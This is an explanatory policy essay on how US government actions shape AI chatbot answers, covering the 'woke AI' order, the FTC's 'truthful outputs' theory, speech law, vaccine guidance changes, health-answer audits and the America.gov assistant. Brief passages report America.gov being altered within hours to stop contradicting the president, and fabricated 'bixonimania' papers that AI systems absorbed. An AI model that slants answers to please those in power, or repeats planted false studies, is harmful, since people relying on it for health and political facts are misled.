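AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) argued that the order encourages companies to censor their chatbots and mimics China's approach. The comparison is only partly fair. A Chinese company can't offer its service to the public without approval, while an American company that ignores the order loses only federal customers, and Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant" to regulate AI in the private market. The order could still change the public's assistant, depending on how a company complies. A company can write a separate system prompt for federal customers without changing anyone else's answers. But if it has to retrain the model, it has a good reason to do so for all users, because maintaining two differently trained models is expensive, though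 nobody has shown that any company has done this.

### The Federal Trade Commission and "truthful outputs"

Bailey's idea that a slanted answer can be consumer fraud now has a federal version. In December 2025 Trump signed another order, aimed at state AI laws. It told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, to explain when that ban overrides state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs" of their models. The order gave the FTC 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press, but the agency's two commissioners did not vote to publish a proposed policy statement for comment until July 2026.

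The FTC argues that people expect an AI system to aim at true and accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers answers toward some other goal is likely to deceive them, at least "absent adequate disclaimers or qualifications", as the law firm Reed Smith quotes the draft. On this reasoning, a company that obeys a state law requiring such steering deceives consumers. Federal law prevails where it conflicts with state law, so it would override the state's requirement. As its example, the FTC named Colorado's law on AI discrimination, which it said "appears to coerce" companies into serving the state's ideological aims. Colorado has since revised the law, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026).

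Critics have attacked nearly every step of the FTC's argument. In a joint comment, the State Attorneys General (2026) agreed that people value accuracy but denied that models start out unbiased, and argued that removing unlawful bias is "a Feature, not a Bug". EFF similarly argues that there is no unaltered model to go back to. This objection badly damages the FTC's case, because if a model has learned from old records to rate equally qualified women lower than men, its rating isn't a "truthful output" that Colorado's law would spoil.

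The final step is even weaker. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to obey both the state and the FTC. The FTC's wording about disclaimers suggests that a company could comply with both by obeying Colorado's law and telling its users that it had done so. Tech Policy Press concludes that the draft contains little argument for overriding state law but sets out an aggressive theory of what counts as deception by an AI company.

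That theory would be the lasting part. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the FTC identifies no false advertisement and no deceived consumer. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Their worry is reasonable, because the FTC can't judge whether a company has steered an answer away from the truth without deciding what the truth is. An agency that relied on other agencies for that would have been wrong about masks in March 2020 and myocarditis in April 2021.

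The theory could also apply to hidden government influence. If an official privately persuaded a company to add "follow current CDC guidance" to its system prompt, the company would be steering answers toward an aim that users couldn't see, which is what the FTC proposes to treat as deception. But the FTC is unlikely to bring such a case while an administration it supports is in office. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that public comments would help the agency write a policy that advances "President Donald Trump's goal" of American dominance in AI.

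The comment period closed on 31 July. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation, lists the FTC as processing the responses. Even a final policy statement is not binding, but companies would learn from it what the FTC might sue them for.

### Whether an AI answer is protected speech

The argument against Bailey's letters relies on the rule in *Vullo* against using threats to suppress speech. That rule applies here only if a chatbot's ranking of presidents is speech, which courts have not settled.

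*Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closest to deciding whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. Megan Garcia sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and the company argued that the output was protected. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech, though she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court took up the question.

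FIRE, which filed a brief in the case, argues that AI is a tool for expression and that the engineers who build it and the users who prompt it are practicing a craft, much as writers and directors do. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) that a model's output is not speech in the legal sense, because speech requires someone who intends to communicate something and a model intends nothing. On their view, users have no right to receive the answers either, because there is no speech to receive. The ACLU (2026) takes a position in between in its comment to the FTC, saying that people use AI models for many purposes and that only some of these count as speech or editorial activity.

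The Supreme Court's opinions in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) offer some support to each side. The majority treated a platform's choice of what to show in its feeds as expression, and Techdirt cites the case against the FTC. Justice Barrett joined the majority opinion but asked in a concurrence whether the same would hold if a company left those choices to an AI tool, since it might then be unclear that any human had made them.

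A company probably has the strongest claim to protection for answers it has deliberately shaped. If OpenAI's staff decide how ChatGPT should handle contested questions and train it accordingly, they are making something like an editorial decision. If the ranking was an unplanned result of the training data, nobody at OpenAI chose it. Bailey's accusation of fraud is most plausible if the companies designed their chatbots to disfavor Trump, but that would also make the ranking look most like an editorial opinion. He could avoid this problem only by finding a false statement in the companies' advertising and suing over that.

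If AI answers weren't speech, a law letting officials dictate them would be far easier to defend in court. Officials would still need such a law, so FIRE goes too far when it warns that nothing would stop them.

### Terms a government may set as a buyer

Trump's purchasing order is legally easier to defend than Bailey's letters, because a government can choose what it buys. Few people would say the CDC violates the First Amendment when it tells a contractor what to write in a CDC leaflet, and an assistant for federal employees isn't very different.

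The limits apply to what the contractor says outside the contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a government generally can't end a contract to punish a contractor for criticizing it. In a 2013 case about grants to fight AIDS, the Court held that the government could not require recipients to adopt its position on prostitution as their own. By the same reasoning, an agency may require neutral answers from the model it pays for, but may not make the contract depend on what the company's public assistant tells other users.

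The order doesn't cross this line, because it applies to models that agencies buy, and neither does the Energy Department's clause, which covers only AI provided under the contract. But a company may use the same weights to serve agencies and the public. If it retrains its model to keep a federal contract and the answers the public gets also change, the government has influenced those answers without demanding the change. A court would probably call that the company's own choice, much as Barrett did with most of Facebook's removals.

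### Who could sue over an altered answer

The company that makes an assistant could sue most easily, because an official's threat would injure it directly. The NRA had to show how threats against insurers had hurt it, but OpenAI would not have that difficulty with a letter addressed to it. But like the radio stations that dropped songs about drugs in 1971, the company has little to gain from a fight. Douek told Platformer that the formal rule "doesn't matter" if companies have political incentives to appease.

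A writer whose work an assistant stopped retrieving would be the nearest equivalent to a social media user whose post was deleted. If an official persuaded a company to exclude a scientist's articles on the lab-leak hypothesis, the scientist would be in much the same position as Jill Hines was with Facebook, and would have to show that the official's request caused the exclusion. But scientists get no notice when an assistant stops retrieving their articles.

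The remaining possible plaintiff is the user. Under *Murthy*, a listener who sues needs a concrete, specific connection to the speaker. Someone who asks an assistant a question and gets a personal reply has a much closer connection to it than a Facebook user has to a stranger's post. In 1976 the Court let consumers challenge Virginia's ban on advertising prescription drug prices, although they wanted only to read the advertisements, and the consumers won. A patient who wanted an accurate answer about a vaccine's side effects could make a similar argument.

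The patient would then face the question that *Garcia* left open. A right to receive speech requires a speaker, and Atkinson and colleagues argue that there isn't one. Even a court that disagreed would want proof of the kind the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lacked, that government pressure caused the change in the assistant's answers. An archive of its answers to the same question over time could show that they had changed, but not why.

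The consent decree of March 2026 wouldn't help an AI company, because it names five social platforms and no AI assistant. It also doesn't restrain Missouri's attorney general, because Missouri signed it as a plaintiff.

FIRE's proposed disclosure law, the SMART Act, would cover what federal officials say to online services, including chatbots, about moderating content. It wouldn't have applied to Bailey, a state official who published his letters himself, though FIRE wants similar state laws. Lawmakers would also need to make sure it covered contracts. When the Energy Department decides that a model's answers are biased, it sends the contractor a written notice, and the clause doesn't require either of them to publish it.

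## Tests of AI health answers after official guidance changed

A government can also influence what AI assistants tell people about vaccines by changing its own advice, without writing to any company. Since May 2025, the US government has changed its position on COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children, tried to shorten the list of vaccines it recommends for every child, and rewritten a web page on autism so that it contradicts the evidence. During the pandemic, platforms mostly relied on the health authority to decide what was true, and an assistant that did the same today would sometimes mislead people.

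A West Health-Gallup survey found that about a quarter of Americans turn to AI with health questions, and that roughly 14 million have skipped a medical visit because of what a chatbot told them, according to George Washington University's *New Studies Raise Red Flags About Using AI Chatbots for Medical Advice*.

### COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children

On 27 May 2025, US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. He did not wait for the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), the panel of outside experts that normally advises the CDC on vaccines. Within days, the CDC softened the change for children by telling parents to decide with a doctor, an arrangement called shared clinical decision-making.

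Kennedy then removed all 17 members of ACIP and chose replacements. The new panel voted in September to downgrade the recommendation for COVID-19 vaccines more broadly.

The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional body for US children's doctors, had advised the CDC on vaccines for decades. In August 2025 it broke with the agency and recommended a COVID-19 vaccine for every child aged 6 to 23 months and for older children at higher risk. It said other children could get the vaccine if their families wanted it. Healthbeat's *Anti-vaccine polices may be slowing, but the damage could be lasting* (2026) reports that the AAP later published its own complete schedule for 2026, with a note that the CDC's schedule "is not currently endorsed by the AAP".

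The two bodies clearly disagreed about vaccinating a healthy one-year-old but were much closer on a healthy ten-year-old, because both left that decision to the family. COVID-19 rarely makes healthy older children seriously ill, most American children had already caught the virus, and Britain had stopped offering the vaccine to most healthy children. The CDC's new advice for that age group was therefore defensible, although Kennedy had reached it by bypassing the people whose job was to check it. An assistant could fairly tell a parent that experts disagree.

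### The CDC's autism page

The change to the autism page was not defensible in the same way. In November 2025 Kennedy told the CDC to remove its long-standing statement that vaccines do not cause autism and gave no new evidence, according to GIH (2026), an association of health funders. On the new page, the CDC called the statement "not an evidence-based claim", said studies had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism, and accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported one.

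The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed at the top of the CDC page with an asterisk. According to a note, the agency had kept it because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the chairman of the Senate health committee. A program that fetched only the heading would have retrieved a claim that the CDC contradicted in the text below it.

In July 2026 the CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism again, and Cassidy said he would support the president's nominee to run the agency. Funk (2026) reports in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement* that the revised page still described the claim that vaccines do not cause autism as not evidence-based.

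The statement that a link between vaccines and autism is "not ruled out" is true but nearly useless, because no study can prove that an effect is exactly zero. Studies can only show that any effect must be very small. A 2019 Danish study of 657,461 children found that those given the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine were diagnosed with autism at 0.93 times the rate of unvaccinated children, with a plausible range of 0.85 to 1.02. This result is compatible with no effect and hard to reconcile with an increase of more than about 2%.

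The CDC could fairly object to that one study because babies get several other vaccines before MMR, but researchers have also examined vaccine ingredients and dosing schedules. AcademyHealth, a professional body for health researchers, counts more than 50 high-quality studies, with data from over 15 million children, and says no credible study among them found a link between vaccines and autism. *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that, as of August 2026, Kennedy's own search for a link had yet to produce evidence that vaccines cause autism.

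### What the government recommends now

On 5 January 2026 the CDC reduced the number of diseases it recommends that every child be vaccinated against, from 17 to 11. The AAP and other medical groups had already sued over Kennedy's earlier changes, and they asked the court to block this one too. On 16 March Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, largely sided with them, blocking the January schedule, setting aside the new ACIP's votes and barring 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving on it. He concluded that Kennedy had broken a law that requires such panels to be balanced, and called the appointees "distinctly unqualified".

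The government appealed only the part of the ruling about the appointees. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, its lawyers, Woodward and Zorn (2026), complained that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". At the hearing on 6 October, some of the judges doubted that Murphy had properly explained why he could block the appointees. Raymond (2026) reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that by then ACIP had not met since Murphy's ruling and had canceled two meetings.

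Meanwhile, on 10 August, President Trump signed an order announcing "Gold Standard" recommendations, which advise vaccinating all children against 11 diseases and leave COVID-19 vaccination to shared decision-making. The White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) also calls for replacing the combined MMR vaccine with three separate shots once those are available in the United States. The order didn't change the schedule by itself. That would require action by the CDC and ACIP, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's Executive Order Means for Childhood Vaccinations* explains, and ACIP could not meet.

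It is hard to tell a parent whether the US government recommends a COVID-19 vaccine for a healthy five-year-old. The American College of Physicians' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026) reports that Murphy also overturned Kennedy's order of May 2025, but Raymond's account of the ruling does not mention this. A former CDC vaccine official told ARY News (*COVID shots, newer vaccines in limbo*) that one could argue either that the vaccine was recommended, because it was on the schedule, or that it wasn't, because the earlier recommendation covered only the 2025-26 version.

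The answer also depends increasingly on where the parent lives. Some states have adopted schedules that medical societies wrote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule*. In *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), KFF expected the August order to have little immediate effect, partly because of such changes. The main association of health insurers has also promised that its members will cover, until the end of 2026, every vaccine that ACIP recommended as of 1 September 2025. An assistant that relies only on the latest federal announcement could wrongly tell a family that its insurer won't pay.

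### How the new wording affects readers

Robert Böhm of the University of Vienna and colleagues tested the CDC's autism page in an online experiment published in *Science* in 2026. They divided 2,989 American adults into three groups. One group read the page's earlier text, which stated that vaccines do not cause autism. Another read the text that replaced it, and a control group read neither. Participants then rated statements about vaccines, science and government on a seven-point scale.

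People who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier and were less willing to get the recommended ones, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*. They also trusted the CDC less and leaned more toward conspiratorial explanations. The effects were similar whatever party people supported, so the text did not just confirm what Kennedy's admirers already believed.

The researchers assigned the texts at random, so the experiment is good evidence that the wording caused the difference. But they measured what people said just after reading, and some of those people would presumably have vaccinated their children anyway. It is also hard to tell which part of the new text caused the difference. The University of Copenhagen (2026) describes the experiment as a test of what happens when officials stress uncertainty where the research is fairly clear, but the new text also accused health authorities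 of ignoring evidence, and that accusation alone could lower trust.

A separate trial suggests that an assistant's answer could matter about as much as an official page. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania had some parents talk to a chatbot about vaccinating their child and gave others standard public health material. Both raised parents' intention to vaccinate by about the same amount, but after 45 days more of those who had read the written material still intended to vaccinate, according to TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?*. If a few minutes with accurate text can persuade a parent, a few minutes with a chatbot that repeats the CDC's new text could probably dissuade one. This is a guess, because nobody in the trial got misleading text.

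### Audits of health answers

Nicholas Tiller and colleagues carried out the best-known recent audit of health answers in February 2025, before any of these changes, and published it in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each. Ten questions were about vaccines, and the rest covered cancer, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated each of the 250 answers. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) reports that they found 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

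The researchers chose subjects on which misinformation is common, and some questions contained a false assumption. One question, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), was how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits. These figures therefore don't mean that half of all health answers are bad. The models were also nearly two years old by the end of 2026, and their successors are much more capable.

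The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, as one would expect if they do well where the medical literature is large and mostly consistent. But they answered nearly everything in the same confident tone, with few caveats, so a reader could not have used tone to tell a good answer on vaccines from a bad one on stem cells. They refused only two questions, and their references were on average only 40% complete.

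BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that Grok gave 29 highly problematic answers out of 50, but that count probably includes answers that were only somewhat problematic. All five chatbots in the audit together gave only 49 highly problematic answers, so Grok alone would account for well over half of them. That is hard to reconcile with the same release's statement that the chatbots did not differ significantly in quality.

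The audit is useful mainly as a baseline, as is a GPT-4 reply reported in Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information*. When researchers asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, whether vaccines are linked to autism, it answered that there was "no credible scientific evidence" for the claim. The CDC's page matched that answer at the time, so the reply can't show whether it was based on the CDC's guidance or on the studies.

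To find out, a researcher would need answers from before and after November 2025, and would need to separate the effect of the page from the effect of new model versions. One way is to ask the same questions with web search on and off. A model without search answers from its training data, which contains decades of text saying that vaccines don't cause autism, while a model with search may read the CDC's current page. In simplified form:

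$$\text{effect of the page} = (S_2 - S_1) - (M_2 - M_1)$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the shares of answers that suggest a possible link before and after the change, with search on. $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the same shares with search off. If the share rises from 2% to 20% with search and from 2% to 5% without it, the page and other websites' coverage of it would account for about 15 percentage points of the increase with search.

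The CDC's July 2026 edit gives researchers a second date to check. If answers changed with the page both times, a coincidental model update would be an unlikely explanation. The calculation could still miss slower effects, because the new text will also enter the training data of later models and change their answers even when search is off.

### America.gov

On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a US government AI assistant. It answers questions in a chat window and promises "simple answers only from official government sources". Its developers had help from Google's Gemini and from Grok, according to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026).

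On the day of the launch, Kennedy told a summit of his "Make America Healthy Again" movement that AI would free people from "medical tyranny" and offer a second opinion better informed than any doctor's. If officials claim that a vaccine prevents infection and transmission, he said, AI "may say it actually doesn't do that". For COVID-19, an accurate AI answer would be that the vaccines prevented a good deal of both at first and that the effect faded.

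Ezekiel Emanuel, a cancer specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Kennedy will be disappointed. He argued that models learn from the medical literature, so people get "medical expertise" from them. A spokesperson for Kennedy's department replied that this was only "one narrow use" of AI, and that Kennedy wanted people to compare their own health data with the evidence (Perrone, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*).

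Emanuel is probably right about a general-purpose assistant, and GPT-4's answer on autism supports his view. But America.gov is a poor check on public officials because its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. If it keeps strictly to its promise, it has to treat the CDC's autism page as reliable and leave out the AAP.

Céline Gounder, a doctor and CBS News correspondent, asked America.gov 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health subjects. Her article, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026), was published the day after the site launched and reported that it got some things right and others wrong. One doctor's 37 questions can reveal particular errors, but they are too few to estimate how often the site makes them.

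At first, the site's answers contradicted President Trump on several subjects, including his false claim to have won the 2020 election. The site then stopped answering some political questions but still contradicted him on others, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Legum reports that the change came within hours of the launch. Retraining a large model takes longer than that, so somebody probably edited its instructions or added a filter.

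The government runs the service and can decide what it answers, so no company was under pressure. But the episode is a rare public example of how quickly an operator can change an assistant. Journalists noticed the change because they had tested the site on its first day and kept the replies.

Perrone also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the sponsors of Kennedy's summit, alongside more than a dozen companies with business before the government. Sponsors paid up to $300,000. Robert Malone, a vaccine critic whom Kennedy had put on ACIP, called it "classic pay-to-play". There is no sign that sponsorship changed any model's answers. But in 2021, Facebook and YouTube also wanted good relations with the administration, which made their employees more anxious about its complaints.

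### What developers tell their models

AI companies publish guidelines for how their models should behave, and some address official sources. The most direct is Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, under which Claude should match its confidence to the evidence even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". This appears to mean that Claude should not repeat the CDC's autism page as fact. The same rule would have meant that a model in March 2020 should not repeat the Surgeon General's claim about masks.

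The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec told models to put factual accuracy first, describe significant views fairly, favor views that reliable sources support, and point out when a view was inaccurate. Applying this guidance depends heavily on which sources count as reliable. Most people would have ranked the CDC among the most reliable sources on vaccines, so a model could follow the guidance and still give the new page too much weight.

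xAI has published instructions for Grok. In July 2025 they told it to look for sources representing all parties on contested subjects and to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Looking for all parties is sensible advice on a tax dispute. On vaccines and autism, it could lead a model to give a handful of weak papers the same space as studies of millions of children.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but a model may not behave that way. An operator can also add its own restrictions. Google and xAI both had technology in America.gov, where the operator has limited the model to government sources. So the same model might give a parent one answer in its maker's own app and a different one on a government website.

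### Three answering rules

A developer could have an assistant repeat the national health authority's position, follow the balance of opinion among expert bodies, or weigh the studies itself and state how uncertain the evidence is. The table applies each rule to three questions on which official positions caused problems. The answers are invented, but each follows from the authority's position, the expert bodies' views or the study findings at the time.

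| Rule | Do masks protect the public? (March 2020) | Is the virus man-made? (March 2021) | Do vaccines cause autism? (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the national authority | "No, and healthy people shouldn't buy them." Too certain, and the CDC reversed it within weeks | "No." Probably right, but more certain than US agencies were that August | "Studies haven't ruled it out." Misleading |
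| Follow the balance of expert bodies | "Healthy people don't need them." Too certain as well | "No, and a laboratory accident is extremely unlikely." Too certain about the accident | "No." Right |
| Weigh the studies and state the uncertainty | "Nobody knows yet, and hospitals need them more." Right | "Probably not, though a natural virus could have escaped from a laboratory." Right | "No. Large studies have found no link." Right |

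Repeating the national authority's position does worst here, partly because authorities were wrong in these cases. From early 2021, all three rules would have given the right answer on whether vaccines prevent severe COVID-19. Repeating the authority's position is also the correct rule when someone asks what the official position is, such as which vaccines the CDC recommends or what a school requires, regardless of the evidence behind it.

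The rule's worst weakness is that the assistant's accuracy depends on who runs the agency. When Kennedy had the autism page rewritten, an assistant following the rule would have started misleading people the same day, with no change to the model. The rule would also give people in different countries different answers to the same factual question. China's government blames imported frozen goods for the pandemic, so an assistant in Beijing would have to say the same.

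Following expert bodies corrects the answer about autism, but it would have helped little with questions about masks. In March 2020 the WHO gave healthy people much the same advice as the CDC, although several Asian governments recommended masks. Agreement among experts is strong evidence only when they reach their views independently. If three bodies each get one question in ten wrong and their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong about 3% of the time. If they all rely on the same early studies and worry about the same mask shortage, a majority could be wrong nearly 10% of the time, so consulting three would be little better than consulting one.

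Someone also has to decide which bodies count as expert authorities. ACIP had been an obvious choice for decades, and it kept its name and official role after Kennedy appointed new members in June 2025. A model that simply counted expert panels would still have included it. A developer that dropped ACIP from its list at that point would have been judging a government's appointees nine months before a court did, and could have expected an angry letter from that government.

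The public might accept that judgment more readily than expected. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans More Likely to Accept Guidance From AMA Than CDC* reports a survey that asked Americans whom they would follow if the CDC and the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, disagreed about a vaccine's safety. Among Republicans, 31% chose the AMA and 13% the CDC, but 32% would follow neither, compared with 8% of Democrats. An answer that relies only on expert bodies' recommendations gives people who would follow neither group no reason to believe it.

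Weighing the studies looks best in the table, but the table overstates how well it works because those answers rely on hindsight. A model in March 2020 would have had to read a set of small influenza trials with no significant result and conclude that nobody knew whether masks worked. Three years later, many commentators read similar trials and concluded that masks don't work. A model could easily have made the same mistake and, judging by Tiller and colleagues' audit, would have sounded just as confident.

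The published studies can also be a biased sample of the evidence. A model could have been given every paper on the virus's origin available in March 2021 and still had no evidence of what was in the Wuhan laboratories' records, or that some of the scientists who wrote "Proximal Origin" had privately taken a laboratory escape seriously. A careful reader allows for such missing evidence, which takes judgment about institutions as well as data.

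Some studies are fake. In 2024 researchers invented an eye disorder called "bixonimania", supposedly caused by too much screen time, and put fabricated papers about it online. The papers named a university that doesn't exist, and one stated that the whole thing was made up. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that AI systems still picked up the disorder within weeks. Anyone who wanted assistants to find a link between vaccines and autism could publish fake papers that are much harder to spot.

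Stating uncertainty is also risky, because a model can do it on every question. "Nobody knows for certain" was the right answer on masks in March 2020. The same answer on vaccines and autism would be close to what the CDC now tells people, and Böhm and colleagues' experiment suggests that it would make some readers less willing to vaccinate. The rule works only if the model can tell open questions from settled ones and plainly answers "no" when the evidence supports it.

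A developer could combine the rules so that a mistake in one is easier to catch. The assistant would answer from the evidence, check the answer against several expert bodies, and report the national authority's position, with its date, whenever it differed. A parent could then verify each statement separately. On vaccines and autism, the assistant might say that large studies have found no link, that the AAP agrees, and that the CDC has said otherwise since November 2025 without publishing new evidence. On a COVID-19 vaccine for a healthy five-year-old, it could explain that the AAP leaves the choice to the family, that the federal recommendation is legally unclear, and that the parent should check the state's and insurer's rules.

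Even this would not have helped much with masks, because the assistant would have found little disagreement to report in March 2020. Its answer would have depended almost entirely on how well it read the trials.
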